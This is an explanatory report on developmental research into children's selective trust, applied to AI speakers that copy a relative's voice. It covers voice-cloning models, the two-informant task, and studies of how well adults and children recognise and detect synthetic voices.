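# How young children decide whether to trust AI speakers that sound like familiar people

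## The question and how it is studied

Young children know many things because somebody told them. As Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues pointed out in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), a child can't check for herself that the Earth is round or that germs exist, so she takes other people's word for it. Psychologists call this kind of information testimony and its source an informant. Children show selective trust, meaning they believe some informants more than others because of cues such as a record of right answers or a familiar face.

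Children now get information from machines as well as from people. A voice assistant is a device or program that answers spoken questions aloud, such as Amazon's Alexa or a chatbot with a voice. Its synthetic, or computer-generated, voice can now sound like a particular person the child loves.

Suppose a speaker is reading *Little Red Riding Hood* to a four-year-old in bed. It uses a copy of her grandmother's voice, made from a short passage her grandmother once read into a phone. Halfway through, the child asks whether wolves live in the woods behind the house, and the speaker says no. Her grandmother never said that; a language model, a program that composes text, wrote the answer, and a speech program spoke it in her grandmother's voice.

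The answer may well be true, but the child's reasons for believing it (Grandma knows the woods, Grandma is usually right) are reasons to believe her grandmother. They have no bearing on how often the language model is right about wolves. Psychologists use "calibration" to mean how closely a child's trust in an informant matches how often that informant is right. A child could be well calibrated about her grandmother and still have no idea how far to trust the speaker.

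An AI speaker can sound familiar in three ways, and they give a child quite different evidence.

One kind of familiar voice is a product voice that the child hears every day, such as Alexa's standard voice or that of Poe the AI Story Bear, a teddy bear that reads out AI-written stories (Speech Technology, *Skyrocket Adds ElevenLabs Voice to Plai Line*). Her familiarity with the voice at least comes from the device itself, including any silly things the bear has told her. However, OpenAI offered outside developers six preset voices for its speech service, each built on a 15-second sample from a professional actor (Willison, 2024). Two unrelated apps can therefore speak in the same voice while running different software, and a child who has learned to rely on one may carry that trust over to the other.

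An AI speaker can also have the child's own accent without sounding like anybody she knows. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, a speech model from September 2026, lets users set the accent, pacing and emotion (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*). Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) treat an informant's social identity and past accuracy as separate bases for children's choices. A person's accent is weak but real evidence, because somebody who talks like the child's neighbours probably grew up near them and uses their words for things. A developer chooses a synthetic voice's accent, so it isn't evidence of such a background.

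A voice clone is a synthetic voice made from recordings of a particular person to sound like that person. It is the hardest of the three for a child to judge because she associates it with all her past experience of that person.

### How voice cloning works

Until recently, a company that wanted a computer to speak in one person's voice needed hours of studio recordings of that person. Voice-cloning systems avoid this by first learning about speech in general from recordings of many other people. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model that the Chinese Qwen team trained on more than 5 million hours of recordings in ten languages. A model learns from such recordings how written words turn into sound and how one speaker's voice differs from another's.

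The model can then copy a new voice without further training. The user supplies a text and a short sample of the voice, and the model speaks the text in that voice. Qwen3-TTS can use the sample in two ways. It can convert the sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and generate speech to match. Or it can use the sample and its transcript as the start of a recording and continue in the same manner, which better preserves the person's rhythm and intonation.

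*VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how a model produces the sound. The model first generates a mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers that records how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch at each moment, with 100 bands and about 94 time steps per second. It fills in a coarse version of the grid from left to right, with each step depending on the steps before it, and two further stages add the fine detail. A separate program, the vocoder, then converts the finished grid into audio. In the paper's notation, the model estimates p(X | y), the probability of a spectrogram X given y, the text and the voice sample.

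Two parts of a cloned voice matter to a child. The voice sample determines how it sounds, and the text determines what it says. The text can come from a storybook, a chatbot or a stranger. If the voice is a grandmother's, the sample conveys nothing about what she knows or would refuse to say.

AI models can copy voices well. Guan and colleagues ran a transcription program on their model's English test sentences, and it got 1.15% of the words wrong, or roughly one in 87. A second program, which compares voices, scored the similarity between copy and original at 0.753, where 1 would be a perfect match. These machine measurements are weak evidence of what a listener notices. Microsoft tested its MAI-Voice-2 model with listeners and reports that they often could not reliably tell its speech from real human speech.

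Voice cloning now takes only a few seconds of recording. Qwen3-TTS can work from three seconds. According to Mistral's *Text to Speech* documentation, its model needs two to three seconds and captures accent, emotion and speaking style. ElevenLabs, a large seller of synthetic voices, asks for ten seconds for its Eleven v4 model, as Rakt reported in *Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes* (2026). Google asks for 30 seconds and checks for consent first, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. Three seconds is about one sentence, so a birthday message on an answering machine would be more than enough. Google's consent check protects only people whose voices are copied through Google. The Qwen team released its models for anyone to download and build on, so asking permission is up to whoever builds the product.

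### What companies have shown and sold to families

Amazon made the idea famous on 22 June 2022, when it played a video at a conference in Las Vegas in which a child asks, "Alexa, can Grandma finish reading me The Wizard of Oz?" Alexa's usual voice agrees, and then the speaker switches to the voice of the child's grandmother, which Fortune (2022) described as soft and kind. According to OPB's *Amazon’s Alexa could soon speak in a dead relative’s voice* (2022), Alexa's head scientist, Rohit Prasad, said the system needed less than a minute of recording and offered it as a way to make the memory of a dead relative last.

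GeekWire reported that Prasad also told the audience that "human attributes of empathy and affect are key for building trust". He was talking about trust in a companion, which is different from believing what the companion says about wolves. A warm voice does not help a listener decide whether to believe such claims. Amazon gave no release date and did not say what precautions might accompany a release.

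A similar toy was already on its way to shops. In May 2022 the Japanese toy maker Takara Tomy announced Coemo, an egg-shaped speaker. According to SoraNews24 (2022), a parent reads a sample passage into a phone app, which builds a voice profile and sends it to the speaker. The speaker can then narrate any of 45 stories in the parent's voice, including ones the parent has never read. A family can register several voices, such as those of grandparents. Coemo was due to go on sale that autumn for 12,980 yen, then about 105 dollars. Gizmodo stressed that it is for entertainment only and, unlike an ordinary smart speaker, does not answer questions.

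The current equivalents are phone apps, and several of them do copy a relative's voice:

- The developer of Noctales asks a parent to record 15 phrases once, after which the child hears every story in that voice. The app runs entirely on the phone. After each story it also asks the child what she loved most, and it adapts later stories to her answers.
- SleepyVoice clones parents and grandparents from a few seconds of speech, according to the developer's description in AppGoblin's *SleepyVoice* (2025), an entry in a database of apps. The entry shows no user ratings.
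- Snoozly, which sells unlimited AI stories for $2.99 a month, lists "Dad's voice narration" among its recent improvements. It has 31 ratings.

Judging by their ratings, these products seem to be small, and the better-known AI storytelling products work differently. Poe the bear speaks in the toy's own voice, which comes from ElevenLabs. Meta's experimental StoryKit app, which the company was testing in Mexico in July 2026, generates a story with illustrations, narration and music from a character, setting and lesson that the user picks, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta testing StoryKit, an AI iPhone app that creates ‘personalized children’s stories’*. Creative Tonies, small figures that play audio on a children's speaker, do carry a relative's voice, but tonies' *Never Run Out of Stories* suggests that families have the relative record the story or a favourite lullaby, so the child hears a real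 recording.

Companies also sell toys that talk with children in other voices. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, defines AI toys as dolls, robots and stuffed animals that connect to the internet to chat with children, answer their questions and tell them stories. It tested three of them, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbots can also tell a child whether monsters are real.

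None of the products above is marketed as a grandmother who answers questions. The case of the wolves in the woods combines two things that companies sell separately. Engineering is no longer much of an obstacle to combining them, since Qwen3-TTS can begin to speak within a tenth of a second and Mistral recommends its model for live voice agents. One family has already built something similar. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother whose 15-year-old son could ask her AI clone for advice while she was away. The clone reportedly copied her personality and values, which a voice sample does not capture. A 15-year-old knows he is talking to an AI, but it is much less clear that a four-year-old would.

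### The two-informant task

Most of what psychologists know about selective trust comes from the two-informant task, in which two people give a child conflicting answers and the child chooses between them. (Some researchers call it the conflicting sources paradigm, as in *Development of strategic social information seeking*.) Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, used a typical version with children aged three to five. One trial goes like this.

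A child sits with an experimenter in front of a screen. The experimenter has already introduced two women in a film, one in a pink shirt and one in a black shirt. The child sees a photograph of an object she probably can't name, such as a grey rubber squeegee. The experimenter asks whether the child knows what it's called. If she offers a name, the experimenter says it probably isn't that.

The ask question comes next. The experimenter says that one of these people can help and asks, "Which person would you like to ask", the one in pink or the one in black? Neither woman has said anything about the object yet, so the child can only go by what he or she already thinks of them.

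In the film, a man puts the squeegee on the table and asks each woman in turn what it is. One says, "That's a snegg," and the other says, "That's a hoon." The experimenter stops the film, repeats who said what, and asks the endorse question: "What do you think it's called, a snegg or a hoon?" The child can answer in words or by pointing.

Both names are invented, so the child can't know the right answer, and neither word is more plausible than the other. If she prefers one, it should be because of who said it. Corriveau and Harris also controlled for the women's shirts and faces by showing the films at two preschools. One woman taught at each, so the teacher one group of children knew was a stranger to the other group.

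A child who guessed would pick a given informant half the time, so researchers compare a group's average with 50%, which they call chance. For example, *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, a study of whether preschoolers trust teachers who hand out prizes, compares both of its measures with chance.

Each child usually gets four trials of each type. One in 16 children who are only guessing will choose the predicted informant all four times, so a single child's score is weak evidence. The average for 20 guessing children will fall between about 39% and 61% in most experiments. An average of 70% from a group that size is therefore good evidence of a real preference, while 55% could easily be luck. An average near 50% doesn't show that the children were indifferent, because half of them may have firmly preferred one informant and half the other.

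To learn which cues matter, researchers vary what the child knows about the informants before the test. One informant may be the child's own teacher, a robot, or someone with a foreign accent. To study accuracy, researchers add accuracy trials, in which the two informants first name objects the child already knows. For example, one calls a brush a brush and the other calls it a plate. Pasquini and colleagues varied how often each informant was right. The two informants were right 100% and 0% of the time in one film, and 75% and 25% in another, which brings the task close to a test of calibration.

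The task measures which of two informants a child prefers, and the child has to pick one. If she picks her teacher over a stranger, we still don't know how firmly she believes the teacher, or whether she would have believed the stranger if the stranger had been the only informant. This limits what we can learn from the task about a speaker in a bedroom, where no second informant offers a different word.

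Children's answers also vary more than the averages suggest. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, a study of whether children and adults trust a teacher or the internet, cites work in which the same child chose differently when the content of the task changed or when she repeated it on another day. In another experiment it cites, the group sided with the accurate informant, but individual choices shifted with the order of presentation, the child's mood, or a wish to be silly. The study gives this variation as a reason to doubt that the format captures why children choose as they do. This objection seems stronger against predictions about a particular child than against a difference that recurs across groups, where the effects of mood and silliness should largely cancel out.

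## Recognising a voice and hearing whether it is synthetic

When an AI speaker reads in her grandmother's voice, a child will probably recognise the voice as Grandma's, and she may or may not notice that a machine is producing it. Recognition (knowing whose voice it is) and detection (hearing whether a human or a machine made the sound) are separate abilities. Until recently people seldom needed detection, because a voice that sounded like Grandma was hers unless somebody was doing an impression, and even a phone call or an old tape carried words she had really said. Children get a lot of practice at recognising voices but hardly any at detecting copies of them.

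### How children learn to recognise voices

Children begin to recognise voices before birth. For *Effects of Experience on Fetal Voice Recognition* (2003), Kisilevsky and colleagues held a loudspeaker about 10 cm above the abdomens of 60 women at the end of pregnancy. They played a tape of either the mother or a female stranger reading a passage. The mother's voice raised the fetus's heart rate and the stranger's lowered it, and both effects lasted four minutes.

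Newborns will also make an effort to hear their mothers. Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother's voice* describes how Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer showed this in 1980 with ten babies less than three days old. Each baby sucked on a nipple wired to recording equipment, and the length of the pauses between bursts of sucking determined whether the baby heard its own mother or another woman reading a Dr. Seuss story. Eight of the ten changed their pauses in the direction that produced their mother's voice.

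With only ten babies, there was about a 1 in 18 chance that eight or more would change their pauses in the direction that played their mother's voice, even if they were changing them at random. The finding is convincing mainly because other researchers have repeated it. Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015), in *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen*, review 35 years of sucking experiments and describe the preference as robust, whether the mothers read nursery rhymes or chatted rather flatly to another adult. DeCasper and Fifer's babies had spent at most 12 hours with their mothers, so they must have learned the voice mostly in the womb. Newborns don't show the same preference for their fathers, although they can tell their father's voice from another man's.

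Moon and colleagues let 36 newborns suck to hear a recording of the word "baby", spoken by the mother or by a stranger. The babies sucked 28.7 times a minute for their mothers and 27.0 times for the strangers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, earlier brain recordings had shown that newborns respond differently to the word when their mother says it than when a stranger does. So a child can recognise a voice without doing anything an observer would notice.

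Children find it much harder to learn a new voice. *Learning to Recognize Unfamiliar Voices* (Orena, Mader and Werker, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which 16-month-olds could learn to match two voices to two characters if one speaker was a man and the other a woman, but not if both were women. Orena and colleagues then used an easier task to test 26 children aged 12 months and 30 aged 24 months through their families' webcams. Each child saw two cartoon women, one of whom said a made-up word three times. Ferns then covered both women's mouths, and one of them said the word again. A child who had learned the first woman's voice should keep looking at her if she spoke again, and look at the other woman if the voice changed.

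The 12-month-olds kept looking at the first woman whichever voice they heard. The 24-month-olds looked across, but only for words such as "yom" and "wem", whose consonants convey more of a speaker's voice than those in "gut" or "dup". This evidence is fairly weak. The older children's result only just reached statistical significance. The younger ones also failed to match sounds to a cartoon dog or owl, which suggests that the task was too hard for them in other ways.

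By the age of four, children recognise most of the voices they know. Spence, Rollins and Jerger (2002) tested three-, four- and five-year-olds on the voices of 20 cartoon characters. The three-year-olds recognised 61% of them, the four-year-olds 81% and the five-year-olds 86%. All three age groups did better with characters they could name than with those they couldn't. A four-year-old probably knows the voice of a grandmother she sees every week better than those of most cartoon characters, so she would rarely fail to recognise it. She may do worse with a grandmother who lives abroad and phones at Christmas, and a family in that situation might well buy a cloned voice.

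Recognising a voice after hearing it only briefly takes much longer to develop. Mann, Diamond and Carey (1979), in *Development of Voice Recognition*, tested children aged 6 to 16 and adults on unfamiliar voices. Scores improved sharply between six and ten, nearly reaching adult levels, then fell before recovering by 14. Children's recognition of unfamiliar faces follows much the same course.

Part of the difficulty may be that young children don't hear small differences between voices. In *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children*, Nagels, Gaudrain and colleagues (2020) gave 58 Dutch children aged 4 to 12 a touchscreen game. Three sea animals spoke the same made-up word, such as "bakimo", and the child tapped the one that sounded different. The game made the difference smaller after two right answers in a row and larger after a wrong one, until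 it found the smallest difference the child could hear.

The odd animal had a lower pitch in some rounds and seemed to have a longer vocal tract in others. The vocal tract is the passage from the voice box to the lips, and it is longer in bigger people. By about the age of eight, children could hear differences in vocal tract length as well as adults could, but even the 10- to 12-year-olds were behind adults on pitch. A clone with a slightly wrong pitch would therefore probably fool a four-year-old more easily than it would fool her mother.

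### Familiar voices are easier to understand

Children also follow speech more easily when they know the speaker. In *The role of long-term target and masker talker familiarity*, Flaherty (2024) recorded the mothers of 24 children aged 8 to 13 reading short sentences. Each child then had to repeat one woman's sentences while competing speech played from the same loudspeaker. A computer adjusted the loudness to find the level at which the child got half the important words right.

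Children could follow a stranger who was 2.9 decibels quieter than the competing speech, and their own mother when she was 6.2 decibels quieter. This 3.3-decibel difference means a mother's voice needed a little under half the power of a stranger's. The benefit was about the same for the youngest children as for the oldest. When the mother's voice was the competing speech, children were no better at ignoring it than a stranger's.

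Much younger children may benefit too. Flaherty cites an experiment in which infants aged six to eight months recognised words from their mother while another woman was talking. A voice can also become familiar within days. In an earlier experiment by Flaherty's group, children aged 8 to 12 heard one voice in a computer game over five days, and then understood words in that voice better against classroom noise. If younger children learn as quickly, a talking toy's standard voice could become easier to follow within a week of a child getting the toy.

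The advantage of a familiar voice seems to apply only to words children already know well. Researchers at New York University found that a familiar voice did not help school-age children with words outside their vocabulary, according to Medical Xpress' *Children understand familiar voices better than those of strangers* (2014). The two-informant task uses invented words, so if a child accepts her own teacher's "snegg" over a stranger's "hoon", it is probably not because she heard "snegg" more clearly.

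Parents may therefore have good reason to want a story in a familiar voice, since a tired child in a noisy house should follow it more easily. None of these experiments used clones, but a clone that sounds enough like the mother should give much of the same benefit. The child would also understand the chatbot's answers more easily, whether they were right or wrong.

### How well adults detect synthetic voices

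Adults can often pick out an AI voice that isn't based on anyone in particular, but they do much worse with clones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 people from about four minutes of recordings each, using a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. They also made 40 generic voices, which the software invents to fit a chosen gender, age and accent. In each of three experiments, 50 British adults heard single sentences and judged whether each speaker was a human or an AI. One experiment mixed real voices with generic ones, another mixed real voices with clones, and the last used all three kinds. This is how often the listeners answered "human":

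| Kind of voice | Real and generic | Real and clones | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 81% | 62% | 72% |
| Clone | not used | 58% | 70% |
| Generic AI voice | 41% | not used | 39% |

People who answer "human" to almost everything will accept a lot of clones without being bad at telling them apart from real voices. To separate the two, Lavan and colleagues calculated a sensitivity score called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

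d′ = z(real voices judged human) − z(AI voices judged human)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. For clones, 62% becomes about 0.31 and 58% becomes about 0.20, a difference (d′) of roughly 0.10. A d′ of 0 means the listener can't tell the voices apart. For generic voices in the first experiment, d′ was 1.30. With all three kinds of voice together, d′ for clones was 0.13, which was statistically distinguishable from zero but of little practical use.

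Every experiment used the same 40 real recordings, but listeners judged them human 81% of the time alongside generic voices and only 62% of the time alongside clones. People seem to judge a voice partly by comparing it with others they have just heard, which a child who hears only one voice at bedtime can't do.

Lavan and colleagues also made the task harder than it might be at home. They removed breaths and background noise from every recording, including the real ones, and these sounds might have helped listeners identify a real person. However, they ran the experiments in October 2024, and cloning software has improved since then.

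Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested recognition as well as detection. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans, again with ElevenLabs, using only two recorded clips from each. They played pairs of clips to 304 adults and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both.

The typical listener said "same person" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and about 80% of the time when one clip was a clone of that person's voice. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. Listeners could usually tell similar voices apart, but they mostly accepted a clone as the person it copied.

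Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 adults whether single clips were real or AI-generated. These listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They did better than Lavan and colleagues' listeners, perhaps because many of the clips still had breaths and hesitations, and because the listeners had heard examples of both kinds beforehand.

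Some of the clips were of people talking freely, and others were of people reading a script. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, 76.7% of answers were correct for the typical clip of free talk, and 56.7% for the typical scripted clip. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who suspect a fake caller ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation going. A bedtime story is scripted speech, so it is close to the hardest case for the listener.

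Later results are just as mixed. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) reports an average score of 69.8% over 1,681 attempts at its online listening test, and *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) also found adults better than chance at classifying voices. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked any stretch of speech they suspected was synthetic, and they detected fully synthetic speech less often than they would have by guessing. Scores depend heavily on the software, the clips and the question. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that people can't reliably detect synthetic voices unaided, and cites evidence that their performance depends partly on whether they have been warned that they might hear a fake.

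Listeners do seem to notice some difference between real and synthetic speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen's participants were poor at explicitly judging which was which, but their ratings of how mechanical, expressive and clear each clip sounded differed between the two. Similarly, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training with AI voices changed adults' brain responses to the voices but didn't make their judgements any more accurate, much as Moon and colleagues' newborns registered a difference but didn't act on it.

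All these adults were listening to strangers' voices. Someone who has known a voice for years might notice that a clone's laugh is wrong or that it says "darling" oddly. I expect this familiarity to help a parent more than a four-year-old, who knows fewer voices and is worse at hearing small differences in pitch. How adults react to clones of people they know is a separate question, and it seems to depend on how close the likeness is.

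### What is known about children

Very little research has tested children directly, and the closest experiment used texts and pictures instead of voices. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, introduced 37 children aged 6 to 10 to a teacher called Ms. Shelby and an AI called SmartBot, and showed them SmartBot writing a story and making a picture of a dog. The children then saw 128 short texts and pictures and said whether Ms. Shelby or SmartBot had made each one. They knew that exactly half were SmartBot's.

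The children were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while a comparison group of 49 adults was right 59% of the time. Children who used more technology at home did worse. The pictures and texts came from fairly old AI models, so output from newer ones would presumably be no easier to spot. A computer voice read every text aloud, including Ms. Shelby's, so the children couldn't have used the voice as a clue. Langer and colleagues wrote that no earlier published work had directly examined whether children can tell human-made from AI-made material.

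In *Children’s preferences for virtual agents with natural and synthetic voices*, Veneziano, Sarno and colleagues (2026) showed eight animated characters, four with human voices and four with synthetic ones, to 132 children aged 4 to 10. The younger children had no clear preference. The older children preferred the human voices and found the human adult voices clearer and more trustworthy.

This result does not show whether the children could tell which voices were synthetic. The older children must have heard some difference, but they may have preferred the sound of the human voices without knowing that the others were synthetic. The younger children may have heard no difference, or heard one and not cared. Lilley, Dossey and colleagues (2025), in *Social evaluation of text-to-speech voices by adults and children*, also studied what listeners think of a synthetic speaker, which leaves open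 whether children know that it is synthetic.

In *Did a Human Say That, or Did AI?*, a Harvard study by the Child-Centered AI Lab, children aged 6 to 10 listen to recorded answers to science questions, decide whether each speaker sounds like a human or an AI, and say how sure they are and why. The researchers vary how the speakers talk, for example whether they use emotional words or hedge. This should show whether children think that a speaker who says "I'm not sure, but I think so" must be a person. A chatbot can easily produce that sentence, so children who rely on it would be easy to mislead. The lab has published a call for volunteers but, it seems, no results yet.

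Nobody appears to have tested whether children under six, the main audience for bedtime stories, can hear that a voice is synthetic. I suspect they would do no better than chance with a good clone, because adults do little better than chance and children aged 6 to 10 couldn't identify AI texts and pictures. But this means extrapolating from older people and partly from other materials, and a fairly inexpensive study could test it.

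Researchers could record a child's grandmother saying ordinary sentences, clone her voice, and have the clone say similar sentences. After each clip, they would ask the child whether Grandma was really talking or a machine was copying her. They would also need clips of a similar-sounding stranger, because a child who can't tell Grandma from a stranger isn't paying attention or doesn't know the voice well enough. Finally, they would need clips of an obviously robotic voice, because a child who says that voice is Grandma may not understand the question, and researchers couldn't rely on that child's answers about the clone.

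### Why recognition comes before doubt

Adults respond very quickly to voices they know. *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, a 2026 review, reports that the brain starts to respond differently to voices than to other sounds after about 150 milliseconds. In an experiment described in *The processing of intimately familiar and unfamiliar voices*, adults' brain responses to the voices of people close to them differed from their responses to strangers' voices within 200 to 250 milliseconds. Further differences followed over the next half second, and the researchers link this sequence to the step from finding a voice familiar to knowing whose it is.

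An adult has usually identified the speaker by the end of "Once upon a time". Detecting a clone takes longer. Barrington and colleagues' clips lasted more than five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones. They still mistook about four in ten clones for real voices, even though detection was their only task.

These timings come from adults hearing real voices, so they don't show exactly how fast a four-year-old recognises a clone. I still expect her to recognise the voice before she doubts it. She only has to match it to one she knows to recognise her grandmother, but she needs a reason to doubt that it is her.

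The speaker itself gives a child little reason to doubt that she is hearing Grandma. Grandma is plainly not inside it, but a child who has talked to her grandmother on the phone has learned that Grandma's real voice can come out of an object while Grandma is somewhere else. Being good at recognising voices does not help either, because a good clone sounds like the right person.

By the time the child asks about the wolves, she has probably decided who is answering. If the answer is wrong, she might blame her grandmother.

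## How children keep track of who has been right

A child may trust a speaker less after a wrong answer, but only if she finds out that it was wrong. Of the cues children use to decide whom to believe, a speaker's record of right and wrong answers comes closest to what they need to calibrate their trust well.

Using a speaker's record of accuracy takes a child four steps. Suppose one woman in a film calls a spoon a duck and another calls it a spoon. The child notices that "duck" is wrong, links the mistake to the woman who made it, and remembers it. Later, when the women give different names to a sprinkler attachment that the child can't name, the child accepts the name from the woman who was right about the spoon.

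A child can fail at any of these steps. To notice the mistake, she has to know what a spoon is. She also has to treat the woman's statement as false, which is hard for a three-year-old. *Epistemology for Beginners*, a study of how children aged two to five understand falsity, gives possible reasons. Young children may know that a pretend game differs from reality without grasping that a person can assert something untrue. The researchers suggest instead that young children do grasp this but are too trusting to act on it.

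A child who notices one of two women call a spoon a "duck" may attach the mistake to the wrong woman, since both are strangers, or forget it by the next day. Or the child may remember the mistake but not think it matters, perhaps because she took "duck" for a joke or doesn't see what a mistake about spoons has to do with sprinklers.

### Why three-year-olds find it harder

Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, tested 119 children in three experiments. In the first, one informant named familiar objects correctly and the other named them incorrectly. Four-year-olds predicted which informant would be right in future, asked her about new objects, and accepted her names for them. Three-year-olds did none of this reliably.

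In the second experiment, the unhelpful informant admitted that she didn't know the names, and this time both age groups preferred the informant who knew them. The third experiment showed that children's trust extended beyond words, for example to what a new object is for.

Koenig and Harris suspected that wrong names confused three-year-olds because the children didn't yet understand that a person can sincerely hold a false belief. Pasquini and colleagues tested this idea with a crayon box that turned out to contain birthday candles. They asked each child what a friend who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Most three-year-olds said candles, but the right answer is crayons.

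Once the researchers allowed for age, children's scores on this test didn't predict whom they trusted. The 18 children who got every question about the box wrong still favoured the more accurate informant more often than chance. The test was hard, and even the four-year-olds did no better than guessing, so it may have missed a link. But children apparently don't need to understand how people come to make mistakes in order to distrust someone who makes them.

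Pasquini and colleagues also made the two informants easier to tell apart. The experimenter called each woman by the colour of her shirt, the women kept the same seats, and each named four familiar objects instead of three. Three-year-olds now preferred the accurate woman more often than expected by chance, so they had probably struggled earlier partly because they lost track of who had said what.

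### One mistake or a running count

Few people are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues used four pairings of a more accurate woman with a less accurate one. The table shows how often children sided with the more accurate woman on the ask and endorse questions. The first experiment included 40 children and the second 52.

| Accuracy of the two women | Age 3: ask | Age 3: endorse | Age 4: ask | Age 4: endorse |
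|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, first experiment | 61% | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, second experiment | 58% | 55% | 72% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 49% | 51% | 53% | 62% |

Three-year-olds did better than chance only when one of the women had made no mistakes. Four-year-olds did better than chance with every pairing, with one exception. When one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, the children were no more likely to ask the more accurate woman, though they did accept more of the names she gave.

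Pasquini and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds trust everyone at first and stop trusting anyone who makes a single mistake. By that rule, a woman who gets one object wrong is no more trustworthy than a woman who gets all four wrong. Some children objected when the experimenter asked which of these two women was "not very good" at answering, because they thought neither was good at it.

Four-year-olds seem to keep count of how accurate each informant has been. In the simplest version, each informant starts at zero and loses a point for every mistake. The women who were 100% and 0% accurate end up with scores of 0 and −4, the 75% and 0% pair with −1 and −4, and the 75% and 25% pair with −1 and −3. The gap is smallest for the last pair, which would explain why children's preference for the more accurate woman was weakest there.

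Four-year-olds could instead be tracking the proportion of mistakes. These experiments can't distinguish this from counting mistakes, because every informant named the same number of objects. Pasquini and colleagues suggested adding an informant who is right on four objects out of eight. A child who counts mistakes would trust her no more than an informant who gets four out of four wrong, since each has made four mistakes.

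Whether children count mistakes or track how often someone is wrong matters for a device they talk to every day. An AI speaker that gets ten of 500 questions wrong has a far better record than a neighbour who gets five of ten wrong, but it has made twice as many mistakes. A child who only counted mistakes would wrongly trust the neighbour more.

A good record can also lead a child to accept a name she should know is wrong. In the film with the women who were right 75% and 0% of the time, both women misnamed the same object once. One might call a ball a cookie, for example, while the other called it a dog. In the first experiment, seven of the 40 children accepted one of the wrong names, usually from the woman who had been right before. The experimenter had just repeated both wrong names without giving the right one, so some of these children may have been playing along rather than believing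 the name.

These informants were all strangers to the children, whereas children already have experience with a familiar teacher, like those in Corriveau and Harris's films, before the experiment begins.

### How long the preference lasts and how strong it is

Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant*, showed 44 children one woman who named four familiar objects correctly and another who got all four wrong. They then tested the children on new objects straight away, a day later and a week later. Three-year-olds accepted the accurate woman's names 78% of the time at first, 71% the next day and 67% after a week. For four-year-olds, the figures were 80%, 83% and 78%.

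Every session also included questions about which woman was better at naming things, and these may have helped the children remember. So Corriveau and Harris ran a second experiment with 42 children and asked those questions only at the end. The preference still lasted, although it was weaker after a week than after four days.

Pasquini and colleagues took this persistence as evidence that children don't see the mistakes as jokes. A child who thought the woman was being silly would have little reason to distrust her a week later.

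The children got no new evidence about either woman during that week, whereas a talking toy may speak every night. Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out that an informant's reliability is likely to change over time, so listeners have to keep revising their opinion. A software update could suddenly make a chatbot more or less accurate without changing its voice.

Most of these experiments tested only 20 or so children of each age, so pooled results are a better guide to how strong the preference is. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, statistically combined 51 studies of children aged three to six in three meta-analyses. Children showed a medium-to-large preference for the informant who knew more, and four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to endorse what that informant told them.

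Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, had already collected effect sizes for experiments on past accuracy. The usual measure is d, which for a comparison with chance is

d = (average score − 0.5) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the children's scores spread around the average. The median effect for three-year-olds was 0.60 on the ask question and 0.61 on the endorse question, compared with 0.80 and 0.96 for four-year-olds.

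Pasquini and colleagues' results help to interpret these effect sizes. Their three-year-olds endorsed the woman who was always right 67% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which gives a d of about 0.63. With the same spread, a d of 0.96 corresponds to about 76%. So a typical group of three-year-olds sides with the accurate informant about two times in three, and a group of four-year-olds about three times in four. These preferences are clear, but children still side with the less accurate informant fairly often, even though her mistakes were usually glaring.

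Children's preference for the accurate informant can disappear when that informant is less appealing in some other way. In the 2020 meta-analyses, children aged four to six favoured a more knowledgeable informant with negative social characteristics over a less knowledgeable one with positive characteristics, but three-year-olds didn't. The 2019 review reports median effects of −0.03 and −0.17 for young children when social factors competed with accuracy, which amounts to no preference for the accurate informant. The 2020 result is probably the better guide for four-year-olds, because the 2019 medians don't separate the ages and are cruder summaries than pooled estimates.

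In *How Children Learn From Others*, Sobel and Finiasz analysed 63 papers on word learning with 6,525 children, most aged two to five. Children got better with age at choosing whom to ask, but their answers to the endorse question hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the meta-analyses, in which four-year-olds endorsed the knowledgeable informant more often than three-year-olds did. The difference may arise because Sobel and Finiasz included experiments with a single informant, while the improvement on the endorse question showed up mainly when two informants gave conflicting names.

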